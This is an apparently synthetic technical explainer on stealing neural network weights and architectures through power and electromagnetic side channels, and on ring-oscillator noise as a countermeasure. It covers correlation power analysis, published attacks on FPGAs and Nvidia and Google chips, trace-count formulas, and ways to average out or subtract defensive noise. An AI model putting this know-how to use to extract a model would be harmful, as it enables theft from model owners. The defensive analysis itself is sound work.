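# Hardware noise injection against theft of neural networks by power analysis: ring oscillators, voltage noise and their limits

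## How a neural network leaks through its power use, and how ring oscillators add noise

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights, which its makers adjust by training until the outputs are good enough to use. The weights are arranged in an architecture, a sequence of layers of various kinds and sizes that the input passes through. Both are expensive to develop. *SoK*, Potluri and Koushanfar's survey of attacks on neural network hardware, cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, and a company's product can depend on a far smaller network. The network often runs on a chip outside its owner's control, such as in a camera or a car that somebody else has bought, or on rented hardware in a data centre. The owner can encrypt the weights in memory, but the chip has to multiply with them to run the network, and multiplying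 uses electric power.

Power analysis means measuring a chip's power use and inferring secrets from it. Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun introduced the method in 1998 to extract keys from encryption devices such as smart cards, and researchers have since applied it to neural networks. It is one method of model extraction, which means recovering a network's architecture, its weights or a working copy of it without permission. A possible defence is to add circuits to the chip that draw current irregularly and so obscure the signal. The usual choice is the ring oscillator, a small loop of logic gates that keeps switching while it has power. Most of the evidence about this defence comes from encryption circuits, so it may not all apply to neural networks.

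### Why the current depends on the data

Nearly all digital chips use CMOS technology, in which a logic gate draws very little current while its output stays at 0 or 1, and a short burst when the output changes. The burst charges or discharges the wire and the transistors behind it, which together act as a tiny capacitor. For a whole circuit the average power of this switching is

P = α · C · V² · f

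where α is the activity factor (the share of the circuit that switches in a clock cycle), C the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. The last three stay roughly constant while a network runs. The activity factor does not, because it depends on which bits change, and that depends on the numbers in the calculation.

An attacker predicts power use by counting bits. If a register, which stores one number, holds 10110010 and the chip overwrites it with 11011001, five of the eight bits flip. If the new value were the same as the old one, no bits would flip and the register would draw almost no power. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, use this pair to illustrate the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two binary numbers differ. A simpler measure, the Hamming weight, counts the 1s in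 a single number, so 10110010 has a weight of four. As a rule of thumb, the distance suits a register that takes a new value and the weight suits a value that travels along a shared set of wires. Both measures are approximate, because a rising bit and a falling bit use slightly different amounts of power, and gates also leak a steady current that has become a larger share of the total as transistors have shrunk. They are still useful to attackers, who only need predictions that rise and fall with the real power.

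The current reaches the gates through the chip's power distribution network, meaning the wiring and regulators that supply it. That network has some resistance R and some inductance L, so the voltage at the gates sags by

V_drop = I · R + L · (dI/dt)

where I is the current. The first term grows with the amount of current and the second with how abruptly it changes, so a layer that sets many multipliers going at once produces a visible dip. The dip also spreads to other circuits on the same supply. An attacker can therefore measure at a distance from the target. The same fact gives the defender an opening, because a noise circuit elsewhere on the chip disturbs the reading without any change to the neural network itself.

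### Two attackers

Yao, Kiaei and colleagues (2021), in *Programmable Ring Oscillator (PRO)*, describe the two situations that most of this literature assumes. In one, the attacker has the device on a bench. They insert a small shunt resistor into the supply line and use an oscilloscope to record the voltage across it, which is proportional to the current. The result is a power trace, a series of measurements over one run of the computation. A common variant replaces the resistor with an electromagnetic (EM) probe, a small coil close to the chip that picks up the magnetic field of the changing currents. The two methods are closely related. When Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, attacked a small Nvidia graphics processor, one of the best probe positions they found was between two capacitors of its power supply.

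The other attacker never touches the device, which is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic circuits the user can configure after manufacture. Several customers of a cloud service could in principle rent parts of the same FPGA. The design tools keep the customers' circuits logically separate, but all the circuits share one power distribution network, and a customer can build a voltage sensor out of ordinary logic.

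The standard sensor is the time-to-digital converter (TDC), which works because gates slow down when the voltage falls. A clock edge enters a long chain of delay elements, and at a fixed moment a row of registers records how far it has travelled. If the edge has passed fewer stages, the voltage is lower because something on the chip is drawing more current. Meyers (2026) explains in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* that designers usually build the chain from the FPGA's carry logic, the fast links it uses for addition, because the delay between stages is small and even. A newer type, the routing delay sensor, needs only ordinary wiring between a clock input and a bank of registers, so it is easier to deploy and harder for a cloud operator to spot.

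### Stealing weights

Potluri and Koushanfar distinguish theft of the architecture from theft of the parameters, which are the weights and the constants (biases) that a layer adds to its sums. The two thefts place very different demands on the measurement. An attacker who steals both has the original network, while one who steals only the architecture still has to train a substitute and gets an approximate copy at best.

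The usual tool for weights is correlation power analysis (CPA). It works because a chip can't compute a neuron's weighted sum in one step. It builds the sum up as a series of partial sums,

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j · x_j

where x_j is an input and w_j the weight that multiplies it. Assume the attacker knows the inputs and has already found the earlier weights, and so knows s_(j−1). They try every possible value for w_j. Each guess implies a value of s_j, hence a number of bit flips, hence a predicted power level for every trace in the collection. The attacker then computes the correlation between predictions and measurements. With enough traces the right guess correlates best, and the attacker moves on to the next weight.

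Guessing nine 8-bit weights one at a time, rather than together by brute force, reduces the number of candidates from 2^72 to 9 × 256 = 2,304. However, the rest of the chip is also switching when a partial sum changes, so a single power trace reveals almost nothing about one weight. The attacker therefore needs many traces, and added noise increases that number.

*A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware* (Dubey and Aysu, 2023) demonstrates an attack on a binary neural network, in which every weight is either −1 or +1, running on an FPGA. The network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images with 784 pixels each. It added up all 784 weighted pixels in a ten-stage tree of adders with registers after each stage. A register after the first stage holds the sum of two weighted pixels, so there are four possible weight combinations. A register after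 the second stage holds the sum of four weighted pixels, so there are sixteen. Dubey and Aysu attacked the second stage and could distinguish the correct combination with 99.99% confidence after about 45,000 measurements. An attacker can then repeat the process for the other registers, neurons and layers.

Sixteen candidates are easy to search, and the attacker in this experiment already knew the architecture. The number of combinations grows exponentially with each further stage of the tree, so the attack targets early partial sums rather than the final ones.

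### Stealing the architecture

An attacker who wants the architecture can use much coarser features of the power trace. A convolution layer, which slides small grids of weights across an image, uses the hardware differently and for a different length of time than a pooling layer, which shrinks the result. The natural method is a profiled attack, in which the attacker runs networks of known structure on a similar device, records their power traces, and trains a model to infer the architecture from a trace. The attacker then applies this model to a trace from the victim's device.

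In *MERCURY*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2023) did this remotely against NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator design. They put NVDLA and a TDC on the same FPGA, running the accelerator at 10 MHz and the sensor at 150 MHz. They generated 160 random networks of 2 to 16 layers and collected about 2,700 training traces and 200 test traces for each. They trained a recurrent network, of the type used for speech recognition, to output the sequence of layers. The attack then needs a trace of only one inference by the victim.

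Their score, also called the layer error rate (LER) in this literature, is the edit distance between the true and recovered sequences of layers, divided by the length of the true sequence. An LER of zero means the sequence was recovered perfectly, and the rate can exceed 100% because the recovered sequence can be too long. The abstract gives an error rate below 1%, which matches the results on the training traces. On test traces, the lowest error rate was 2% when the victim's input was MNIST images and about 15% when it was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

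Even the test figures somewhat overstate the attack's performance. According to the paper, each of the 160 networks supplied both training and test traces, so the attack was tested on new recordings of architectures already used in training. It also recovers only part of each architecture. It distinguishes twelve kinds of convolution by grid size and number of output channels, but gives all fully connected layers one label, whatever their width, and all pooling layers another. Mercury is still a striking result, given how little access the attacker needs, but it doesn't show that the attack would identify the layers of an unfamiliar network with an unusual design at 98% accuracy.

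Yan and colleagues also tested their attack against noise by adding random (Gaussian) noise to the recorded traces in software. The error in this experiment was 5% without added noise, 9% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, 20% at 30 decibels, 34% at 25 decibels and 71% at 10 decibels. They conclude that the attack is highly robust, but it seems sensitive to noise, because the error quadrupled at 30 decibels, where the noise has only a thousandth of the signal's power.

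These results may overstate how well noise protects a network, for two reasons. First, Yan and colleagues define the signal as the power of the whole recorded sequence. If that includes the constant level around which the trace fluctuates, most of the signal carries no information, and the true signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is much lower than the reported decibels suggest. Researchers on power analysis normally define SNR as the variance that the secret computation causes in a trace divided by the variance from everything else, and there is no simple way to convert one measure into the other. Second, an attacker can train on noisy traces. Yan and colleagues do not report doing this, but they did retrain their recurrent model to handle changes in sensor position. When the sensor sat elsewhere on the chip than during training, the model's error rose from 14% to between 25% and 51%, depending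 on the location. After they added a modest number of traces from each new location to the training set, the error fell to between 15% and 23%. Retraining would probably undo some of the damage from noise as well.

Yan and colleagues used a second model that shows which parts of a power trace it relies on, and found that the most informative part usually came very early. They guess that the leak occurs when the processor sends the layer settings to the accelerator, before the arithmetic starts. If so, noise that starts with the first multiplication would miss this leak.

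### Attacks on commercial AI chips

FPGA prototypes with a 10 MHz clock are easy to measure, so thefts that work on them may not work on products. Findings about products have changed quickly.

BarraCUDA was the breakthrough in recovering weights from graphics processors. Horvath and colleagues attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which manufacturers build into cameras, drones and robots. They used the compiled code to work out the order in which the chip adds its partial sums, used a second, identical board to find when each weight leaks, and then ran CPA on EM traces. On the Jetson Nano, with 16-bit weights, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier. The hardest needed up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to collect. (*Securing Deep Learning Hardware (2026)*, a survey, puts the total at around 15 million.) On the newer Jetson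 Orin Nano, with 8-bit weights, they recovered 316 parameters, using an average of 300,000 traces and a maximum of 3 million.

The full network has millions of parameters. Horvath and colleagues needed six minutes of computing per 16-bit weight. At that rate, every million weights would take more than eleven years of processing, though an attacker could divide the work among many machines. They say complete extraction was beyond their means but within those of a well-funded company or state. Extraction is also harder on the Orin Nano because each partial sum in the deeper layers depends on four weights at once, which gives 2^32 candidates unless the attacker can make some inputs zero. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised customers to prevent physical access.

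*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026) is the strongest published attack on weights so far. It targets the Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplication units that do most of the computation in modern networks, and recovered all 288 weights of the first layer of a small test network on the Orin Nano. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, but either is well below the millions that the 16-bit BarraCUDA attack could require. Combining three leaks of the same weight within each trace reduced the number needed to about 10,000 for one example weight. The attacker had to choose the inputs, setting three out of every four to zero.

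A graphics processor runs its threads in groups of 32. BarraCUDA modelled the power use of a single thread and treated the others as noise. Many of those parallel calculations use the same weight with different inputs, so Kraken predicted their combined power use, which made the other threads' activity part of the signal. An attacker can't use a ring oscillator's noise in this way, because it has nothing to do with the weights. But Kraken's improvement does show that an estimate of how much noise is needed to protect a chip holds only for the attacker's current model of the chip.

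The leading attack for recovering a network's architecture is *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), which targets Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator whose internal design is secret. Earlier profiled attacks, such as Mercury, must be trained on networks similar to the victim's. *TPUXtract* avoids this by working one layer at a time. It runs candidate layers on the same device, compares the EM trace of each with the matching part of the victim's trace, and fixes the best match before moving to the next layer. On networks including MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50, it recovered the layer types and settings with 99.91% accuracy, but it doesn't recover weights. The method takes more computation during the attack and requires an attacker who can load their own models onto the device.

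Other recent attacks target the user's data. *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues) targets the inputs to the same Edge TPU. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reads the output of a Llama language model on a Raspberry Pi 5, identifying the correct word among 50 medical and privacy-related ones 97.2% of the time. Kraken also examines language models, in a part it describes as exploratory. Using an antenna and unmodified hardware, it found statistical traces of individual Llama weights in the radiation of an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, and it reports leakage from one metre away through glass.

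Nobody has yet published the theft of a complete, commercially valuable network from a commercial chip by these means, though separate attacks have recovered the exact architecture and the exact weights of early layers. Every attack in this group used electromagnetic (EM) measurements. A coil right above one multiplier picks up that multiplier more strongly than the rest of the chip, and an oscillator in a far corner might disturb this signal much less than it would disturb a measurement across a resistor in the supply line. Results on power noise therefore don't automatically apply to the attacks that currently work best.

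### The ring oscillator

An inverter is the simplest logic gate: it outputs 1 for 0 and 0 for 1. Connect an odd number of them in a loop and no consistent state exists. Whatever value one starts from comes back reversed after a trip around the loop, so every gate flips, and flips again, indefinitely. One full period takes two trips. With n inverters and a delay of t per inverter, the frequency is

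f = 1 / (2 · n · t)

Designers usually control the loop by adding an AND gate to it, with an enable signal as the gate's second input. While enable is 0, the gate always outputs 0 and the oscillation stops. Setting enable to 1 lets the loop's signal through and starts the ring.

Measurements by Yao and colleagues show how far to trust the formula. Their programmable oscillator, on a Xilinx FPGA, can include or bypass groups of inverters, so the loop can have from 1 to 57 of them in steps of four. With 57 inverters it ran at 22 MHz, which implies a delay of about 0.4 nanoseconds per inverter. At that delay, a loop with a single inverter should oscillate above 1,200 MHz, but they measured 123 MHz because the signal also has to pass through the bypass switches and the wiring. On a real chip, t therefore has to include the delay of everything in the loop.

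The formula also explains why designers use many oscillators. It is tempting to think that a longer ring, having more gates, draws more current. Each of its n gates charges and discharges a capacitance C once per period, so by the power formula the ring uses n · C · V² · f. Substitute the frequency and n cancels, leaving C · V² / (2t). A longer ring has more gates that switch proportionally less often. To first order every plain ring draws the same small power, whatever its length, and a short one gives the most disturbance for its area. (The programmable design is different, since the bypassed inverters appear to keep receiving the signal and switching, so its power rises with its frequency.)

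One such ring draws little power compared with an accelerator that adds 784 numbers per clock cycle, so noise generators use arrays of rings. Yao and colleagues describe two earlier designs for protecting ciphers, one with an array of oscillators that switch on and off at random and one with a network of oscillators around the protected circuit. They also report that one of their own programmable oscillators was enough to hide the leakage of a cipher, but a cipher circuit is usually much smaller than a neural network accelerator.

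An array of ring oscillators that runs all the time is of little use, because it adds a nearly constant current, and a constant has no effect on a correlation. The disturbance comes from changes in the number of active rings. If each of N rings switches on or off independently at random, the changes largely cancel and the typical swing grows only with the square root of N, so a hundred times as many rings produce only ten times the swing. If one random number decides how many rings run at once, the swing grows in proportion to N.

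Other circuits can also waste current. A shift register, a row of registers that pass their contents along at each clock tick, flips every bit on every tick if it holds alternating 0s and 1s. Its bursts of current line up with the clock, as the neural network's do. If the board has spare pins, a designer can also switch an output pin. The pin and the circuit board behind it have a far larger capacitance than any wire inside the chip, so by the power formula, one switching pin can use as much power as many internal gates.

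The same ring oscillator can also measure the supply voltage. When the voltage drops, the inverters slow down and the frequency falls roughly in proportion, so counting oscillations over a fixed interval gives a reading of the voltage. A ring at 100 MHz completes 100 oscillations in a microsecond, so a 1% change in frequency changes the count by one, and finer readings require a longer interval. Meyers notes that oscillator sensors are slower than TDCs for this reason and that cloud operators can detect them more easily. Yan and colleagues nonetheless cite an earlier remote attack that used ring oscillators as sensors to infer the structure of a neural network on an FPGA. Banning ring oscillators to prevent such attacks is awkward for a cloud operator because defenders use them too.

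Adding noise is a form of hiding, a class of defences that weaken the visible link between power and data by adding noise, smoothing the current or shifting operations in time. Hiding leaves the data unchanged, and a patient attacker may still find them. The main alternative, masking, splits each secret value into random shares so that no single share depends on the secret. For instance, to multiply a pixel p by a weight w, a masked circuit draws a fresh random number r, computes w · (p − r) and w · r separately, and keeps the results as separate shares. If the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, each share looks random by itself. Dubey and Aysu have built neural network circuits that use masking.

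The designer of a noise generator must still choose a noise schedule, the rule for when the oscillators switch on and how strongly. A random schedule uses a random number generator, regardless of what the neural network is doing. A sensor-driven schedule switches oscillators on in response to the measured supply voltage. *SHIELD* (Morid Ahmadi, Khalid and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to try to flatten the power trace of an RSA encryption circuit. A schedule can also be computed in advance, because a typical network runs the same layers in the same order for every input. Its owner can record the power trace beforehand, work out which additions would mislead an attacker most, and store that pattern on the chip.

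## What statistics predicts about noise and the number of traces

An attacker who finds the traces too noisy can record more of them. For correlation power analysis (CPA), statistics can predict fairly precisely how many more are needed. Researchers worked out the theory for encryption keys on smart cards, but the algebra is the same when the secret is a neural network's weight. Neural networks differ from ciphers in how often they use each secret number and in how much they reveal through slow changes in power, and both differences favour the attacker.

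### How noise weakens a correlation

Take one fixed moment in the computation and compare the measurements at that moment across many traces. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016), a survey of hardware defences, divides each measurement into four parts, following the textbook *Power Analysis Attacks* by Mangard, Oswald and Popp (2007):

P_total = P_exp + P_sw.noise + P_el.noise + P_const

P_exp is the exploitable part, which varies with the value the attacker is trying to predict. Switching noise comes from transistors doing unrelated work, such as another processor core, and the current of a ring oscillator belongs here. Electronic noise covers the remaining random variation, inside or outside the chip. P_const is the same in every trace. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the variances of the parts that change:

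SNR = Var(P_exp) / Var(P_sw.noise + P_el.noise)

P_const doesn't appear, which is why an array of rings that runs all the time is of little use.

If the attacker's predictions follow the exploitable part exactly, the SNR alone determines the correlation ρ between predictions and measurements. des Noes (2024), in *Distribution of Signal to Noise Ratio and Application to Leakage Detection*, gives the relation as

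ρ = √(SNR / (1 + SNR))

For instance, an SNR of 1/24 gives a correlation of 0.2. Imperfect predictions lower the correlation by a fixed factor, which is the correlation between the predictions and P_exp.

The effect of a noise generator follows in two lines. Call the attacker's predictions H, the original measurements T and the added noise R. If R is independent of everything else in the trace, then

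Cov(H, T + R) = Cov(H, T)

Var(T + R) = Var(T) + Var(R)

A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The noise leaves the numerator alone and increases one of the standard deviations, so

new ρ = old ρ / √(1 + Var(R) / Var(T))

This holds for independent noise of any shape. The added variance should be compared with Var(T), the total variance of the original measurement, not with the small part of it that comes from the secret weight.

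*SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* (2023) reports the same pattern for neural network weights in a simulated accelerator. The simulation added zero-mean random noise to each power estimate. As the noise grew, the correlation for the correct weight fell until it was indistinguishable from those for the other candidates. Using more traces improved the attacker's chances again.

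### How many traces the attacker needs

With unlimited traces, any correlation above zero would be enough to identify the right guess, because wrong guesses would have a correlation of zero, or at least a lower one than the right guess. With a limited number, wrong guesses also correlate by chance. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) shows this in attacks on neural network weights using 3 to 50,000 traces. With only a few traces, correct and incorrect weights both had high correlations, and the values stabilized as the number of traces increased.

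Stefan Mangard turned this into an estimate in *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA* (2004), a paper meant to let designers compare defences before they build a chip. (DPA, differential power analysis, is the family of attacks to which CPA belongs.) The estimate rests on a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher. If r is the correlation measured in N traces, then ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) follows a normal distribution, to a good approximation, with variance 1/(N − 3). For the right guess, that distribution is centred on ½ · ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)). For a wrong guess with no true correlation, it is centred on zero. The difference between the two has variance 2/(N − 3). Requiring the gap to be z standard deviations wide and solving for N gives

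N = 3 + 8 · (z / ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)))²

The usual choice is z = 3.719, which gives the right guess a 99.99% probability of ranking above a particular wrong guess. An 8-bit weight has 255 wrong values, so the chance that at least one of them ranks above the right one is at most about 2.5%.

If the correlation is 0.2 without any defence, the logarithm is 0.405 and the attack needs about 680 traces. Adding independent noise with ten times the standard deviation of the original measurement raises the total variance to 101 times the original. The correlation then falls by a factor of √101 to about 0.02, and the attack needs about 69,000 traces, roughly a hundred times as many. Noise with the same standard deviation as the original measurement only about doubles the number of traces needed, to 1,400.

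For small correlations the formula simplifies to N ≈ 28/ρ², so the number of traces is inversely proportional to the SNR. Des Noes derived the same proportionality for a slightly different task, detecting whether a trace contains any leakage, and checked it on real measurements of AES, the standard encryption cipher. At an SNR of 0.044, the theory for a correlation test based on Hamming weights predicted 1,523 traces, and the experiment took 1,400. The agreement is good, although the SNR used in the prediction came from the same measurements.

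The number of traces needed to attack a neural network without added noise varies widely. In *BLACKJACK*, Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023) recovered every weight of a small network on a simple low-power processor, the ARM M0+, from only 100 traces. By Mangard's formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, and tenfold noise would raise the requirement to roughly 12,000 traces. Dubey and Aysu's attack on a binary network took 45,000 traces without added noise, because hundreds of other additions happened at the same time. Tenfold noise would raise this to about 4.5 million, which is still fewer than the up to 20 million traces that Horvath and colleagues collected in ten days for *BarraCUDA*. These projections are calculated, not measured, and the binary network's accelerator would need a stronger noise generator than the M0+ because its own power use fluctuates more.

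Once the noise dominates the trace, increasing the number of traces an attacker needs by another factor of 100 requires 100 times as many ring oscillators if each switches independently, but only 10 times as many if a single random number controls them all.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

Mangard's formula compares the right guess with a wrong guess that has no correlation with the trace. This is often reasonable for a cipher, which scrambles its data so thoroughly that a slightly wrong key gives quite different values. Multiplication doesn't scramble data this way. For example, doubling a weight shifts the binary digits of the product one place to the left, and the number of 1s stays the same if the result still fits the register and both numbers are positive. An attacker who predicts power from the Hamming weight of the product alone can't tell the two weights apart with any number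 of traces, and has to look at a later partial sum, where the addition makes the predictions for the two weights differ.

Suppose the predictions from a wrong guess have a correlation of c with those from the right guess. For weak signals, a short calculation like Mangard's shows that the attacker needs about 1/(1 − c) times as many traces as when the predictions are uncorrelated, or ten times as many if c is 0.9. Added noise multiplies this number by the same factor whatever the value of c.

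The number of traces also depends on the attacker's leakage model. CPA with Hamming weights assumes that power rises linearly with the number of 1s. Tillich and Herbst (2008), in *Attacking State-of-the-Art Software Countermeasures*, measured an unprotected AES program on a smart card and found a maximum correlation of 0.458 with a Hamming weight model but only 0.257 with a Hamming distance model. Mangard's formula gives about 120 traces for the first model and 400 for the second. A designer who tests a noise generator with the worse model would overestimate its protection more than threefold. Kraken improved on BarraCUDA by using a better leakage model, which predicted 32 threads instead of one.

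The operation under attack also has to occur at the same point in every trace. If it does so in only a fraction q of them and the rest contribute nothing, the correlation falls to q times its old value and the number of traces needed rises by a factor of 1/q². Tillich and Herbst tested a program that spread each operation at random over 16 possible moments, and the correlation fell about sixteenfold, as expected. They then added up the power at all 16 moments. The sum always includes the right moment, and if the moments are equally noisy, the correlation falls by a factor of only 4 instead of 16. Ring oscillators don't move the network's operations, so an attacker with a reliable trigger signal keeps the alignment. An attacker who has to align traces by their visible features may lose some of it.

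More sophisticated statistical methods help the attacker little. *One for all* (Mangard, Oswald and Standaert, 2011) showed that the most popular methods of differential power analysis, including correlation and Bayesian attacks, are essentially equivalent if they use the same leakage model. Information theory also limits each measurement to at most ½ · log₂(1 + SNR) bits about the secret when the noise is normally distributed. In the worked example that is 0.029 bits, so learning an unknown 8-bit weight from that moment takes at least about 270 traces, and at least 28,000 with the tenfold noise. Mangard's estimates are about two and a half times as high as these minimums.

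This limit depends on the shape of the noise, and ring oscillators can produce noise of a very different shape. If a random bit turns all the rings in an array on or off together, and the two power levels are far enough apart, the attacker can see which level applies to each trace, subtract it, and recover nearly the original correlation. This is possible even though the variance is large and the formulas predict strong protection. It also works with more levels, as long as the steps between them exceed the remaining fluctuation. The single random number that makes an array efficient could therefore also make its noise easy to remove, unless the steps are small or the level changes too quickly to read. This argument is theoretical, and experiments are needed to show how well attackers can remove the noise in practice.

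A sensor-driven schedule violates the assumption of independence, since the noise circuit reacts to the voltage that carries the signal. The circuit can weaken the signal without adding random noise, but it also weakens the rest of the chip's activity, because the sensor can't separate the two. Cancelling 90% of the signal alone would reduce the correlation about tenfold, but cancelling 90% of both would leave their ratio unchanged. Only noise from outside the chip, mainly in the attacker's equipment, would then become stronger relative to the signal. Smoothing should therefore work best against attackers with poor equipment. A circuit that reacts too strongly could restore the signal with its sign reversed, and CPA works equally well with negative correlations.

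### Averaging repeated runs

An attacker who can run the network several times on the same input can average the traces. The signal is identical in each run. If the added noise has variance σ² and is independent from run to run, the sum of n noise values has variance nσ², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

Var(mean of n runs) = nσ² / n² = σ² / n

A hundred runs therefore reduce the amplitude of the noise tenfold.

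For CPA, averaging repeated runs of the same input can take more runs in total than using a new input each time. Suppose that in the worked example, most of the original variation comes from the rest of the network rather than from the measuring equipment. Averaging 100 runs reduces the oscillators' noise from ten times the original spread to an equal amount. But the rest of the network repeats its computation exactly when the input is the same, so averaging doesn't reduce its contribution. The correlation rises to 0.14, and the attack needs about 1,400 averaged traces, or 140,000 runs. Using a new input every time takes only 69,000 runs, because new inputs average out both kinds of noise.

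Averaging is much more valuable to an attacker who wants the architecture. Methods such as Mercury read the sequence of layers from a single trace, and an averaged trace is simply a cleaner one. As a typical network goes through the same layers whatever its input, the attacker doesn't even have to repeat an input. They need traces that line up and noise that changes between runs. A noise generator that restarts from the same random seed whenever the device is switched on would fail to provide such noise if the attacker restarted it before each run, and averaging would then leave the noise in place. (It would also, as shown below, do nothing against CPA.)

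### One weight, many uses

The N in Mangard's formula is the number of times the attacker observes a secret in use. A weight in a fully connected layer multiplies one number per inference, so for that weight N is also the number of inferences. A convolution layer uses each weight many times per inference. For example, a 5 × 5 grid of weights fits onto a 28 × 28 image, the size of an MNIST digit, in 24 × 24 = 576 positions, and the network uses each weight once at every position. If the hardware handles the positions one after another and the attacker can tell them apart, a single inference supplies 576 observations of each weight. The 69,000 observations in the worked example then take about 120 inferences, and the 680 observations for the undefended chip take two.

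Cryptographers call an attack that combines several points of one trace a horizontal attack. Convolution layers give such an attack an unusually large number of points. To cancel the advantage of 576 uses, a designer would have to increase the noise amplitude by another factor of √576, or 24.

The figure of 120 is a best case for the attacker. It requires the inputs at the 576 positions to be known and varied, but much of an image of a handwritten digit is blank. A blank pixel has the value zero, so its product with any weight is also zero. An attacker who can submit images of random pixels avoids this problem. The figure also requires the noise to differ from one use to the next, but holding it constant over several uses wouldn't help the defender much, because the attacker could compare those uses and subtract the level they share.

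This route may stay open despite the oscillators' noise even if the hardware processes many positions at the same moment. If 576 multiplications by the same weight happen together and the attacker can predict their total power, the variance of the signal is 576 times that of a single multiplication (assuming unrelated inputs), while the added noise is unchanged. The SNR relative to the added noise therefore rises 576-fold, just as the number of observations would have if the multiplications had happened one at a time. Real accelerators fall between these extremes and usually work with several different weights at once, which makes the total power harder to predict.

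The number of weights hardly affects the number of traces. Ganesan and colleagues point out that the attacker analyses each weight separately and so can use the same traces for all of them. The risk of a mistake somewhere does grow with the size of the network. To recover a million 8-bit weights with a 99% chance of making no mistakes, z would have to rise from 3.7 to about 6.5, which triples the number of traces if all the weights leak equally well. Noise therefore forces the attacker to collect more traces, while a network's size adds little protection beyond the extra computing time the attacker needs.

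### Slow features within one trace

Architecture shows up in features that last far longer than a single multiplication. CSI NN, the attack that Ganesan and colleagues reproduced, was carried out on a small ARM processor. Its developers could count the neurons of a layer by eye in an electromagnetic trace. They could also recognise the activation function, the simple formula that a neuron applies to its sum, by how long it took. On average, sigmoid took about 30 times as long as the common ReLU function, and softmax about 140 times as long.

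An attacker can average power over time within a feature that lasts many clock cycles, such as a layer. Suppose two successive layers differ in mean power by D, and the oscillators add noise that is independent in every cycle and has a standard deviation of 10 · D. This noise hides the difference in any single cycle. If each layer lasts 10,000 cycles, however, the noise in its mean is only 10 · D / √10,000 = 0.1 · D. The difference between the two means is then about seven times its uncertainty, so the boundary between the layers is clearly visible in a single trace.

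The result changes if the noise varies slowly. If the oscillators hold each random level for 1,000 cycles, a layer contains only ten independent values, and the noise in its mean is about 3 · D, which hides the step. An attacker would have to average around a thousand traces to see the step as clearly as before. Slow noise does little to protect weights, however, because a weight's effect lasts perhaps a single cycle, and the attacker can subtract the level of the surrounding cycles. Protecting both weights and architecture requires noise that varies both quickly and slowly. These figures make the simplifying assumption that average power is the same throughout a layer.

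CSI NN uses correlation, not slow features, to find the boundaries between layers. Neurons in the first layer correlate strongly with the known input and neurons in the second do not, so the last neuron with a high correlation marks the end of the first layer. Fast noise does hamper this method, because the method is a form of CPA and needs more traces as the noise grows.

### Noise that repeats in every run

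A designer who computes the noise schedule in advance might play back the same pattern each time the network runs. Call the pattern d(t), a fixed amount of extra power at each moment t. At any given moment, every trace in the attacker's collection is higher by the same constant, so

Cov(H, T + d) = Cov(H, T)

Var(T + d) = Var(T)

Adding the same noise pattern to every trace changes neither the correlation nor the number of traces an attack needs. If three measurements are 10, 12 and 11, adding 50 turns them into 60, 62 and 61, which correlate just as well with any set of predictions. In the textbook's terms, the pattern belongs to P_const, even if it varies widely during a run. Attackers already benefit from this effect. Mooney (2025) explains in a lecture at the Georgia Institute of Technology that comparing the same instruction across traces makes the instruction's own power consumption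 a constant, so only the data-dependent part and the noise still vary.

The look of a single oscilloscope trace is therefore a poor guide to protection against CPA. The designer has to measure the variance between runs at a fixed moment, not along one run. Real oscillators make this distinction less sharp because they are not synchronized with the clock. Even if the same rings switch on at the same times, the fine ripple of their current will differ somewhat from run to run. Only that difference counts as noise in the formulas above.

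A repeated noise pattern can still work against a profiled attack. The attacker's classifier was trained on traces of each layer from an unprotected device, and the pattern shifts every trace from the protected device away from those examples. A well-chosen shift could make a convolution layer's trace resemble a pooling layer's. Averaging many runs doesn't help the attacker, because the pattern remains in the mean.

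This protection works only while the attacker doesn't know the pattern. Someone who owns a similar device with the same defence can record protected traces of known networks and train a classifier on them. If the pattern is the same for every network, the classifier only has to learn a constant offset. If the designer computes a separate pattern for each network, the task is harder, but the pattern then depends on the architecture, so an attacker who knows how it was computed could use it as another clue to the architecture.

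## Leakage tests on ciphers protected by randomly switched oscillators

Statistical theory predicts how random, independent noise affects an attack, but a real array of ring oscillators may not produce such noise. Researchers have mostly checked this on circuits that run a cipher, usually AES, and all the experiments in this section use such circuits. Several use a leakage test instead of an attack, which takes less work but gives results that are harder to interpret.

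### How the test works

Test vector leakage assessment (TVLA) tests whether a chip's power use differs between two kinds of input, without trying to recover a key. Goodwill, Jun and colleagues first presented the procedure at a workshop in 2011 and set it out in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (2015). The tester records two groups of power traces with the same key. The chip encrypts the same input every time in one group and varying, random-looking inputs in the other. The tester alternates between the two kinds of run so that slow temperature drifts affect both groups equally.

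If power use doesn't depend on the data, the two groups have the same true average at every moment. The tester therefore computes Welch's t-statistic separately at each time point:

t = (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² / N_A + s_B² / N_B)

where m is a group's mean, s its standard deviation and N its number of traces. The result is the gap between the two averages, measured in units of the gap's own uncertainty. If the averages differ by 5% of the standard deviation and each group has 60,000 traces, t is 0.05 / √(2 / 60,000), or about 8.7.

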